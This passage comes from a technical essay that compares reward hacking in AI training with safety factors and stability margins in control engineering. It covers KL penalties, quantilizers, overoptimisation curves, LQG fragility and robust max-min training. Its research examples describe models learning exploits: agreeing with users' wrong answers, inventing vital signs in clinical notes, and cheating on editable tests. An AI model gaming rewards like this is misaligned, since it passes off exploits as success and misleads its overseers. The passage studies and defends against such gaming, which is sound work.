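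For a pass-or-fail reward, the tail of the error distribution is irrelevant, and the damage depends on how common the exploits become. The editable test in the Countdown task can overrate an output by at most 1, yet it ruined some models.

### What a KL penalty does to a rare exploit

The usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and the reference policy π₀:

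KL = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sum runs over all outputs y. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical, and its unit is the nat. Training then maximises

average proxy reward − λ · KL

where λ is the penalty weight. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another brings no gain, so r(y) − λ · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) must be the same for every output. Rearranging gives

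π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as an update of beliefs, with the reference policy as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

Now suppose that one exploit scores higher than all other outputs, which score the same as each other. Dividing the formula for the exploit by the formula for the rest cancels Z:

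odds of the exploit after training = odds before · exp(score advantage / λ)

The table shows how often the optimal policy uses the exploit.

| Score advantage / λ | Exploit starts at 1 in 1,000 | Exploit starts at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 96% | 2% |
| 15 | 99.97% | 77% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

A ratio of 10 multiplies an exploit's odds by about 22,000, which makes the more common exploit dominant but leaves the rarer one at about 2%. Halving the penalty weight raises the ratio to 20, and the rarer exploit becomes dominant too. An exploit makes up half of all outputs once the ratio reaches the natural logarithm of the initial odds against it. That ratio is 6.9 for an exploit that starts at one in 1,000 and only 13.8 for one that starts at one in a million.

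Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) calculated this optimum for a real model in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had said they believed a wrong answer, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. Before optimisation, it gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The judge that supplied the proxy reward was the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user. With a penalty weight of 0.25, the optimal policy was wrong 37.7% of the time, making the odds of a wrong answer about 19 times as high.

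Actual training only approximates the formula. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared an image generator with a version of it trained on a reward with a small KL penalty. In 128 attempts per prompt, the trained version solved 20 prompts that the original never solved. With 1,024 attempts per prompt, the original solved ten of those 20 but still failed on the other ten. Training had mostly made rare successes common, as the formula describes, but the formula may not account for the prompts that the original never solved. The same could happen with exploits, so a developer who finds none in 1,000 samples from the reference policy cannot assume that the trained policy will have none.

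If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a KL penalty may not limit how far a policy can raise it. Suppose scores exceed x with probability 1/x³. A policy that raises the frequency of outputs scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 to its average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the original policy. Outputs scoring above a million give the same gain at a frequency of one in 100,000, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of K nats can raise the average by no more than √(2K), so a gain of 10 requires at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence. They add that training may not find such a policy, since policies with a large divergence can also score very highly.

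### Quantilizers as a load limit

An authority can keep a weak bridge open by posting a maximum vehicle weight. The limit doesn't strengthen the bridge, and heavy lorries have to take another route. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a similar limit on optimisation, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the paper. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take. It ranks them by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

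Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal version. If D(a) is the base probability of an action a, the quantilizer chooses a with a probability Q(a) of at most D(a)/q. Let c(a) be any harm that the proxy leaves out, with c(a) never negative. Then

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. With q = 0.1, an exploit that starts at one in 1,000 can rise to 1% at most. Its score makes no difference to this limit, so heavy tails are harmless here. Under the KL penalty with a ratio of 10, the same exploit rose to 96%.

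Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. An output can win only if it is among the n candidates, so its probability rises at most n times. Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore have the same cap, but the quantilizer's choice is on average at the 95th percentile of proxy reward, against the 91st for best-of-10. MIRI reports that, in general, no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better than a quantilizer.

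Engineers assess a bridge before they post its weight limit. The designer of a quantilizer similarly needs a base distribution that rarely does harm, but doesn't need to know which actions the proxy overrates. In the Countdown experiments, 1.2% of the worked examples were undetected cheats. A base policy that cheated at that rate could cheat up to 12% of the time with q = 0.1. With q = 0.01, the upper bound would be 120%, which guarantees nothing.

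The cap lowers performance because it limits excellent outputs as much as exploits. If the proxy were perfect and its scores normally distributed, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would average 3.4 standard deviations above the base policy, and one with q = 0.1 only 1.8. With q = 0.1, an excellent solution that the base policy finds once in a million attempts would appear at most once in 100,000.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, using human play as the base distribution. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to stay up and travel. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximised its lean and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the optimisers on all three tasks, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only on the hopping task, with q at 0.01. Imitation did somewhat better on the other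 two. Carey also proved that quantilization loses its advantage when the proxy reward may underrate actions by any amount. Either pure imitation or pure optimisation then has the better guarantee.

The limit also weakens when an agent makes a series of decisions. If it makes ten and quantilizes each with q = 0.1, a sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base policy. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers perform badly. A quantilizer that ranks whole sequences keeps the original limit, but it has to rank them before the agent acts.

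### Measured overoptimisation

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as models are optimised more strongly for a proxy reward. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of the true reward. They had the gold model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

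In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the fitted curves were

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy model. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 candidates. The experimenters chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

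The curves show how far optimisation can go past the best stopping point before all improvement is lost. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at e (about 2.72) times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. But reinforcement learning uses much more divergence for the same improvement, so a limit in nats that suits one method doesn't suit the other.

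Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with them the true reward would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's failures on outputs unlike those in its training data. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so strong optimisation against them did less damage. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, although this may depend on the training settings.

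Later work extended the result to other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested best-of-n sampling on school mathematics problems, where correctness is the true reward and no gold model is needed. As the number of candidates grew, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n sampling rose and then fell. The accuracy of a modified version, which lowered the scores of answers unlike the reward model's usual inputs, kept improving.

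The closest recent counterpart to the 2022 experiments is by Aouad and colleagues. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model as the gold model, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies, and another Qwen3 model to write the answers. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. This peak rose in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, though ln M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. Returns diminish quickly under either fit. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, for example, raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

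Their theory connects the amount of data to the amount of optimisation it can support. In a simplified model with normal rewards, the greatest possible gain in true reward is roughly

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(pM)))

where K is the permitted divergence, σ the standard deviation of true rewards, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks a loss. A hundred times as many comparisons would justify somewhere between 2.3 and 4.6 more nats, which for best-of-n means between 10 and 100 times as many candidates. A developer can use this as a load rating for a reward model, as long as the gold model is a fair substitute for what people want. None of these experiments with gold models tests that assumption.

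### Load-based design when training changes the load

By this analysis, a safety factor calibrated on the reference policy's outputs is reliable under optimisation only when errors are independent of quality and have light tails. Limiting the load, here the amount of optimisation, is still useful. A developer can restrict the number of candidates, stop training early or set a ceiling on the divergence. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a method for choosing the amount of selection that hedges against errors in the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) states the condition that makes a ceiling informative. If the error of any policy at a given distance from the base policy stays below a known bound, then a limit on distance also limits how much the proxy can overrate the result. Without such a bound, a developer can't tell how much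 error the limit allows.

Developers can also measure a reward's errors, as engineers measure loads, but they have to measure them on the outputs that optimisation favours. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a policy's final quality depends on how accurate the proxy is among high-quality responses, and that global measures of its error miss this. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested whether the choice of outputs matters, using a program that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The model that judged the notes rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. They had another model revise the judge's instructions after seeing eight notes with reference scores. In one version the notes came from the original policy, and in the other they came from a policy already optimised against the judge, with extra weight on its rarer outputs.

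Before training, 1.6% of notes had three or more invented vital signs. Training with the first revised judge raised this to 19.8%, while training with the second lowered it to 1.0%. A stronger language model supplied the reference scores, so physicians might have judged some notes differently. The result was similar in the trivia experiment, which had an exact answer key. With 256 labels on the original model's answers, training still produced an error rate above 33%, while the same number of labels on the optimised and reweighted answers reduced it to 2.1%.

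A reward's errors should be measured by a judge that doesn't make the same errors. In Bhatnagar's study, a vision-language model picked the best of 16 images from the untrained generator. People rated these images correct 5.5 percentage points less often than single images from the trained generator. When an automatic judge of the same kind as the picker rated the images, there was no gap, because it accepted more of the picker's mistakes. With a second judge, similar to the reward used in training, the gap was almost twice as large as with human raters. Bhatnagar recommends checking the selected images by hand. For language models, *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes auditing a reward model's highest scores before deployment and also calls for independent verification.

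Finally, developers can cap the reward for any one behaviour. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty never produces an output more than exp(1/λ) times as often as the reference policy does, which is the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = exp(−1/λ). The cap works best when honest work can earn the maximum reward. If a correct solution and an exploit both earn 1, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and cheats 0.1% of the time. Even if training eliminates every failure, only about 1% of outputs will be cheats. If the reference policy solves the problem honestly only 0.01% of the time, about 91% will be cheats. This calculation treats each prompt separately, but a network shares its parameters across prompts, so a trick it learns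 on hard problems may spread to easy ones.

A cap also removes information. Developers of game-playing systems have long clipped changes in score to the range from −1 to 1, often without harm. But Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose actual profits have heavy tails. If its developers clip the reward, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

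## Stability margins in control engineering

Training repeatedly acts on a reward's errors. Control engineers also work with loops in which an error can grow with each pass, and they can calculate how much error a loop will tolerate. A feedback controller measures what a system is doing, compares it with what the system should be doing, and acts on the difference. Engineers call the controlled system, such as an aircraft, a boiler or a submarine, the plant, and they design the controller for a mathematical model of it. The stability margin is how far the real plant can differ from that model before feedback makes it unstable, meaning that disturbances grow instead of dying out.

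### Gain and phase in a simple loop

Feedback works by opposing errors, but every plant responds with some delay. If the error oscillates at a certain frequency, the correction arrives half a cycle late, so it pushes the output down when it is already low and adds to the error. The loop's gain is the factor by which a wave of that frequency changes in size on one trip around the loop. In a simple loop, the wave dies out if the gain is below 1, continues indefinitely if it is exactly 1, and grows if it is above 1.

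The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before it reaches 1 at the frequency where the correction is half a cycle late. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a 360-degree cycle, that would make the correction half a cycle late at the frequency where the gain is 1.

A workshop lecture, NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), includes a loop that is exactly at the limit:

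L(s) = 80 / ((s² + 2.0407s + 4)(s + 5))

An engineer finds the effect on a wave of frequency ω, in radians per second, by setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1. The size of the resulting complex number is the gain, and its angle is the phase shift. At ω = 3.77 the result is −1, so the wave returns at the same size and half a cycle late. The loop therefore oscillates indefinitely, with a period of about 1.7 seconds.

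Halving the controller's gain gives the loop a gain margin of 2. The loop's gain is then 1 at a frequency of 2.82 radians per second, where the lag is 154 degrees, so the phase margin is 26 degrees. An extra delay of 0.16 seconds would reduce the phase margin to zero.

Flight control specifications typically require a gain margin of 6 decibels, a factor of 2, and a phase margin of 45 degrees (Grauer, 2025, *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft*). The halved loop meets the first requirement but fails the second. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes an American military specification whose reasons for such margins include errors in the model, manufacturing tolerances, wear, and mistakes in maintenance. These resemble Hansson's reasons for safety factors.

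A loop can have good gain and phase margins and still become unstable when gain and phase both change slightly at the same time. Engineers therefore also measure the shortest distance between L(jω) and −1 over all frequencies, which accounts for combined changes.

### A guarantee for optimal controllers, and how it fails

From about 1959, control theorists developed controllers that are optimal by a stated criterion. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises the total cost

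∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

Here u is the control and x is the state, the list of quantities, such as position and speed, that determine the plant's future behaviour. The designer chooses the weights Q, which penalises deviations, and R, which penalises control effort. If sensors measure the whole state, the best control is a fixed weighted sum of the measurements.

Rudolf Kalman showed that the resulting loop, with one control input, satisfies |1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency, so L never comes within a distance of 1 of the critical point −1. If the true gain is m times the modelled gain, the loop reaches its stability limit when L = −1/m. For every m above 1/2, that point is less than 1 away from −1, so L cannot reach it. The gain can therefore fall by almost half or rise without limit. The phase margin is at least 60 degrees, because when L has size 1 and is as close to −1 as the bound allows,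 it forms an equilateral triangle with −1 and 0. Lehtomaki and colleagues derive the same limits for several control inputs whose gains, or phases, all change at once, provided that R has no cross-terms between the inputs.

Sensors rarely measure a system's whole state. In the teaching experiments in MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), they measure two of the three state variables of a magnetic levitation rig and only one of a propeller arm's. Engineers estimate the rest with a Kalman filter, which simulates the plant as it runs and corrects the estimated state with each measurement. Adding the filter to the regulator gives linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. If the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian, no other controller has a lower average cost.

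Early applications of LQG control were disappointing. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, describe a 1970s study in which an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, then concluded that the method guarantees no stability margins.

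Doyle's proof is a plant with two state variables and one sensor:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v

The disturbance w has intensity σ, and the measurement noise v has intensity 1. The number m is the true strength of the control, which the designer takes to be 1. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q demands tighter control. The optimal regulator multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter multiplies each measurement error by d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The loop can be stable only if

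d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0

With q and σ both equal to 60, f and d are both 10. The first condition becomes 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0 and the second 101 − 100m > 0, so m must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. A full stability test raises the lower limit to about 0.93. A control 2% stronger than modeled therefore makes the optimal loop unstable. If sensors measured both variables, the same regulator would be stable for any m above 0.2.

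The margin disappears because the optimisation minimises an average over random noise with m fixed at 1. It therefore selects the design with the lowest average, however little that design tolerates other values of m. The filter predicts the effect of each control action assuming that m is 1. When the real effect differs, the filter treats the difference as part of the disturbance and revises its estimate, and the regulator reacts strongly to the revision. The upper limit on m is 1 + 1/(df), which approaches 1 as q or σ grows. Even when both are close to zero, the limit is only 1.0625.

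Doyle suggested deliberately making the filter slightly worse by designing it for noise that does not exist. If the designer assumes that the disturbance enters only where the control does and has an intensity of a million, and keeps q at 60, the loop is stable for m between about 0.27 and 3.1. But the filter lets through more of the measurement noise, and average performance is worse.

Engineers disagree about how much the counterexample matters. Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, concludes that an engineer who only minimises a cost function gets a low-cost but fragile design, and has to write every other concern explicitly into the problem. Ursu and Toader reply that the lack of guaranteed stability margins does not discredit LQG design as a whole. The two views are compatible, because the counterexample shows only that a design that is optimal on average can fail to tolerate small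 errors in its model, so engineers have to check the margins of each design.

Reward training involves a similar tradeoff. Lowering the KL penalty weight raises the average proxy reward, much as raising q tightens control, but then a smaller scoring error is enough for an exploit to dominate the policy.

### Guarantees for a set of plants

Worst-case design begins with an uncertainty set, a collection of plants that the controller must be able to stabilise. Models are usually accurate for slow changes and poor for fast ones, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems* explains, partly because designers leave out fast effects that they don't consider worth measuring. A common form of the set is therefore

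real plant = G(s) · (1 + W(s)Δ(s))

G is the nominal model, and W gives its largest relative error at each frequency. Δ represents what the designer doesn't know about the plant, and it can be any stable system whose gain stays below 1.

The engineer then redraws the loop as two blocks, with Δ in one and everything known in the other. If the gains of the two blocks multiply to less than 1 at every frequency, any disturbance shrinks on each trip and the loop is stable. This is the small-gain condition. For the set above, with a controller K that stabilises the nominal model, it requires that

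‖WT‖∞ ≤ 1, where T = GK / (1 + GK)

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the H-infinity norm, the largest gain at any frequency.

NASA applies the condition to the plant 5/(s + 2), with a model error of 10% for slow changes and about 100% at 20 radians per second. A slow controller has a norm of 0.3, so the errors could be 3.3 times as large as assumed before any of them caused instability, and this 3.3 works like a safety factor for the model. A controller about five times as fast has a phase margin of 76 degrees, far above the usual requirement, but its norm is 1.4 and it fails the condition because it relies on the model at frequencies where the model is poor.

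The condition is exact, and if the norm is above 1, the proof constructs a particular Δ within the set that makes the loop unstable. For the fast controller, this Δ has a gain of 0.70 and makes the loop oscillate at 199 radians per second. Engineers can put it into a detailed simulation to see whether the problem is real. Auditors of reward functions can prove only that a test is faulty, by finding a successful attack like those in Rajan's audit, because a failed attack doesn't prove that the test is sound.

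H-infinity control goes further and chooses the controller that makes the largest gain at any frequency as small as possible. Safonov and Fan report that George Zames introduced the H-infinity norm into control theory in 1981. LQG control instead minimises the average squared gain over all frequencies, which can lead to a different choice. Suppose one controller lets disturbances through at full size at every frequency, while another halves most of them but multiplies those in a narrow band by five. The second has the lower average squared gain if the band takes up less than 3% of the frequency range, but the first has the lower maximum gain however narrow the band is.

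### Using the structure of the error

The small-gain condition can demand too much caution because it allows for every error of a given size, including errors that could not happen. The problem arises mostly in plants with several controls. Lehtomaki and colleagues give an example with two:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u₁ + 50u₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + u₂

The controller sets u₁ = −x₁ and u₂ = −x₂. Either gain, or both together, can rise without limit and the loop stays stable. But if more than 8% of the first control signal leaks into the second actuator with its sign reversed, the loop becomes unstable. Tests that vary one gain at a time would not reveal this.

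The small-gain condition permits errors of only about 0.07 if Δ may include any kind of coupling between the controls. If each control can be wrong only in its own strength and timing, the same loop tolerates errors of up to 2, almost 30 times as large.

The structured singular value, written µ, makes this distinction for any stated structure:

µ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with that structure that makes the loop unstable)

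Here M is the known part of the loop. Doyle introduced the name "structured singular value" and the symbol µ in 1982. The structure can also represent errors in particular physical quantities. For example, NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value* (2025) treats the frequency and damping of a vibration as uncertain. Finding µ exactly can be hard, so engineers often calculate upper and lower bounds instead.

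*Structured Uncertainties* (Recht, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which the tolerance is 2 if all the gains change together and 0.004 if any combination of errors is possible. An engineer can safely use the larger figure only if there is good reason to exclude the other combinations. Developers who train against a set of reward functions would likewise have to justify which errors the set leaves out.

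### The price of suppressing errors

Feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance by |S|, where S = 1 / (1 + L) is the sensitivity. A value below 1 means that feedback helps at that frequency, and a value above 1 means that it does harm. Hendrik Bode's sensitivity integral fixes the total:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π · Σ Re(pᵢ)

The pᵢ are the unstable poles of the loop, and their real parts are the rates at which it would diverge without feedback. The formula holds for any stabilising controller if L falls off quickly enough at high frequencies. If there are no unstable poles, the total is zero, and every improvement at some frequencies is offset by harm at others. Stein (2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture, compares the designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

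Suppose feedback halves all disturbances below 10 radians per second in a stable plant. This contributes −6.9 to the integral. If the designer offsets this over the next 10 radians per second, disturbances there double. If the designer spreads the offset evenly over the next 40, disturbances there increase by only 19%. But the controller can spread the increase evenly only over frequencies where the plant behaves as modelled, a range Stein calls the available bandwidth.

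Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, explain such limits to non-specialists using a stick balanced on a hand, an example Stein had used before them. A stick of length ℓ with its weight at the top falls away from upright at a rate of √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity. If a person can respond usefully up to about 2 cycles per second, the integral implies that disturbances over that range grow on average by a factor of at least 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.2 for a 30-centimetre stick and 12 for a 10-centimetre stick, however skilled the person is within that range.

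The X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, was about as hard to balance as a stick one foot long. It diverged at a rate of 6 per second, and Stein put the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second. If the pilot needs good control up to 3 radians per second, the peak sensitivity is at least

exp((6π + 3) / 40) ≈ 1.7

That peak guarantees a phase margin of only about 34 degrees. Several design teams had argued for years over why nobody could meet the 45-degree requirement. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed that requirement for it.

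Grauer re-examined the case with detailed models of the X-29 and found that 40 was a reasonable figure but that Stein had given the wrong reasons for it. The limit came mainly from the actuators and the control law, so a designer can partly change the available bandwidth. For the X-59, a newer NASA aircraft, the shortcut was too imprecise to set design limits. A bandwidth estimated from the hardware made the aircraft look more robust than its detailed models did, although those models still had acceptable gain and phase margins. The integral is exact, but the accuracy of estimates based on it depends on the assumed bandwidth.

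Reward functions have no known equivalent of this law. Correcting a faulty test doesn't by itself make another test worse. The lesson about checking what is achievable still applies, since a short calculation could have settled the X-29 teams' argument early.

### Failures outside the modelled set

A small-gain guarantee applies only to the plants in the uncertainty set. In 1989 a prototype of the Saab Gripen, a Swedish fighter that is unstable without its controller, crashed on landing. Citing press reports from before the official findings, Stein says that the hardware probably worked and that the control laws became unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed of movement. Linear models omit such limits. When Stein added one to simulations of the X-29, the aircraft recovered from small commands but diverged after a command that was only slightly larger.

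The set of errors that a robust design allows for may leave out errors in the controller itself. *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1997) gives examples of controllers, designed by several optimal and robust methods including H-infinity and µ, that become unstable after vanishingly small changes to their own coefficients. The methods allowed for errors in the plant model but assumed that the controller was exact. These controllers usually had very poor gain and phase margins too, so the older and simpler check of those margins would usually have revealed the weakness.

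In *Architecture, constraints, and behavior* (2011), Doyle and Csete make a broader claim, that fragility in some respects is a necessary consequence of robustness in others. One of their examples is the internet's basic protocols, which engineers designed to survive physical attacks on the hardware of a small network with trusted users. The hardware is now more reliable than the software, and the users are the least trustworthy part, so the old design has security problems. *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008) examines a related hypothesis by Carlson and Doyle, that highly evolved biological networks resist some disturbances and are very sensitive to others. For linear feedback loops, a trade-off of this kind follows from Bode's integral. For networks and organisms, the claim rests on examples, which don't show that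 every gain in robustness must bring an equal loss elsewhere.

In most control problems, a small effect that the set omits may never matter. An omission is more dangerous in reward training, because training makes any behaviour that the reward overrates more common. Controllers that adjust themselves during operation create a milder version of this problem, since they can drive a plant into conditions their designers never modelled.

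## Training against the worst reward in a set

H-infinity control chooses a controller by its worst performance over a set of plants. Reward training has a direct counterpart, in which the uncertainty set contains reward functions, any of which might be the true reward. The developer looks for the policy π that solves

max over π of [ min over R in the set of J(π, R) ]

where J(π, R) is the average reward that π earns under R. The inner step finds the reward function in the set that is least favourable to π. The outer step picks the policy for which that least favourable score is highest. If the true reward is in the set, the policy will earn at least that score. Scoring each output by the lowest of several trained reward models is a cruder version of the same idea.

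The difficult part is choosing the set. It has to contain more than the proxy to give any protection, but a set of every conceivable reward function is useless, because every policy does terribly under at least one of them.

### Looking for a proxy that cannot be hacked

Developers would not need a set of rewards if they could find a single proxy that never ranked two policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues proved that, except in trivial cases, no such proxy exists when all policies are considered, but their short proof relies on policies that make a random choice at the start and stick to it. In a hallway, an agent following such a policy picks left or right at random and keeps going that way. A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities every time a situation recurs, so an agent whose stationary policy mixes left and right wanders back and forth.

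The result also holds for stationary policies, for a geometric reason. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less and the rewards as weights. If these visit counts can change a little in any direction, some small change will raise the total under one reward and lower it under the other, unless the two rewards are equivalent apart from scale. Considering only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem, because both groups leave room for such changes.

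A finite list of policies, by contrast, can have an unhackable proxy that ties policies the true reward ranks differently. If we gradually alter the true reward until it reverses the order of some pair of policies, that pair ties just before the reversal. The altered reward at that point reverses no pair, so it is an unhackable proxy on that list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem left out, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Two policies always break this condition, and any proxy that distinguishes between them either agrees with the true reward or reverses it.

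A developer who only has to choose among ten finished versions of a model could therefore, in principle, use an imperfect proxy with complete safety. But the proof constructs the proxy from the true reward, so it doesn't help anyone find such a proxy. The proxy can also have little room to differ from the true reward. An example from Skalse and colleagues has two situations and two actions, which give four deterministic policies. For each order in which a reward can rank these policies, only one pair can be tied without making all four equal.

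*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also applies the definition to models of the environment, which correspond to a control engineer's model of the plant. On large sets of policies, an inexact model almost inevitably ranks some pair in the wrong order. Control engineers still design safe controllers with inexact models, because they need acceptable performance across a set of plants and don't have to rank every possible controller correctly. The theorem therefore gives good reason to stop looking for an unhackable proxy, but it doesn't show that imperfect proxies are unusable.

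### Correlation with the true reward

In an early proposal, *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued that a reward function, written with particular training situations in mind, is evidence of what its designer wants. If the designer of a delivery robot pictured only grass and paving, the reward function carries no information about ice, and many different true rewards fit it equally well. Their method infers which true rewards would explain the designer's choice, then plans cautiously in new environments. In their experiments, this helped reduce harmful side effects.

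In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan define the evidence more simply. Designers usually choose a score that goes with good results when they imagine ordinary behaviour. In a simulated motorway where a few self-driving cars merge with human traffic, high average speed goes with short journeys as long as everyone drives normally. The paper calls a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the behaviour of a reference policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Average speed is hackable because the trained cars block the slip road, so traffic already on the motorway moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in one of its proofs and notes that it is less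 strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let g be a policy's proxy gain, meaning how far its average proxy reward exceeds the reference policy's, in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference policy. Measure the true gain in the same way. Let μ(b) be the share of time that the policy spends on a behaviour b (a particular action in a particular situation), and μ₀(b) the share for the reference policy. These shares are the policies' occupancies, and the chi-squared divergence measures how far apart they are:

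χ² = Σ (μ(b) − μ₀(b))² / μ₀(b)

Part of the standardised proxy follows the true reward, and the remainder has a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can gain at most √((1 − r²)χ²) from the remainder. Subtracting this from the proxy gain leaves

true gain ≥ (g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Training can therefore maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan call this occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, or ORPO.

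The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities one situation at a time, so it can miss a slow drift. One test environment simulates a diabetic patient, with a proxy reward that prioritizes low insulin costs. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy action by action, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. An occupancy penalty counts the time spent there. With no penalty, the true reward was −599,000. With the best KL penalty on actions it was −73,400, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72,600. With the chi-squared penalty on occupancy it was −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, comparing occupancies is the same as comparing action probabilities.

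Chi-squared divergence also penalises making rare behaviour more likely much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the earlier example, raising the probability of some outputs from one in a billion to 1% adds only about 0.15 nats of KL divergence, but gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. If the proxy's variance is finite, g cannot exceed √χ², so a large proxy gain always implies a large chi-squared divergence.

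The guarantee can be too conservative to be useful. For any r between 0 and 1, *Correlated Proxies* constructs an environment where some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards, yet no policy has a bound above zero. Staying near the reference policy can also give up most of the possible improvement. In a simulator of pandemic lockdowns, training with the best occupancy penalty raised the true reward from −12.3 to −10.2, while training on the true reward itself raised it to −2.7.

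### The least favourable reward

ORPO trains on one proxy and penalises movement away from the reference policy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) solve the max-min problem directly. Their uncertainty set contains every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. They fix the mean and variance of these functions so that the rewards are comparable.

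Any reward in this set, once standardised, equals r times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy and has a variance of 1 − r². The policy gains r·g from the first part regardless. An adversary, an imagined opponent who picks the worst reward for the policy, can choose only the remainder. The worst choice gives

true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

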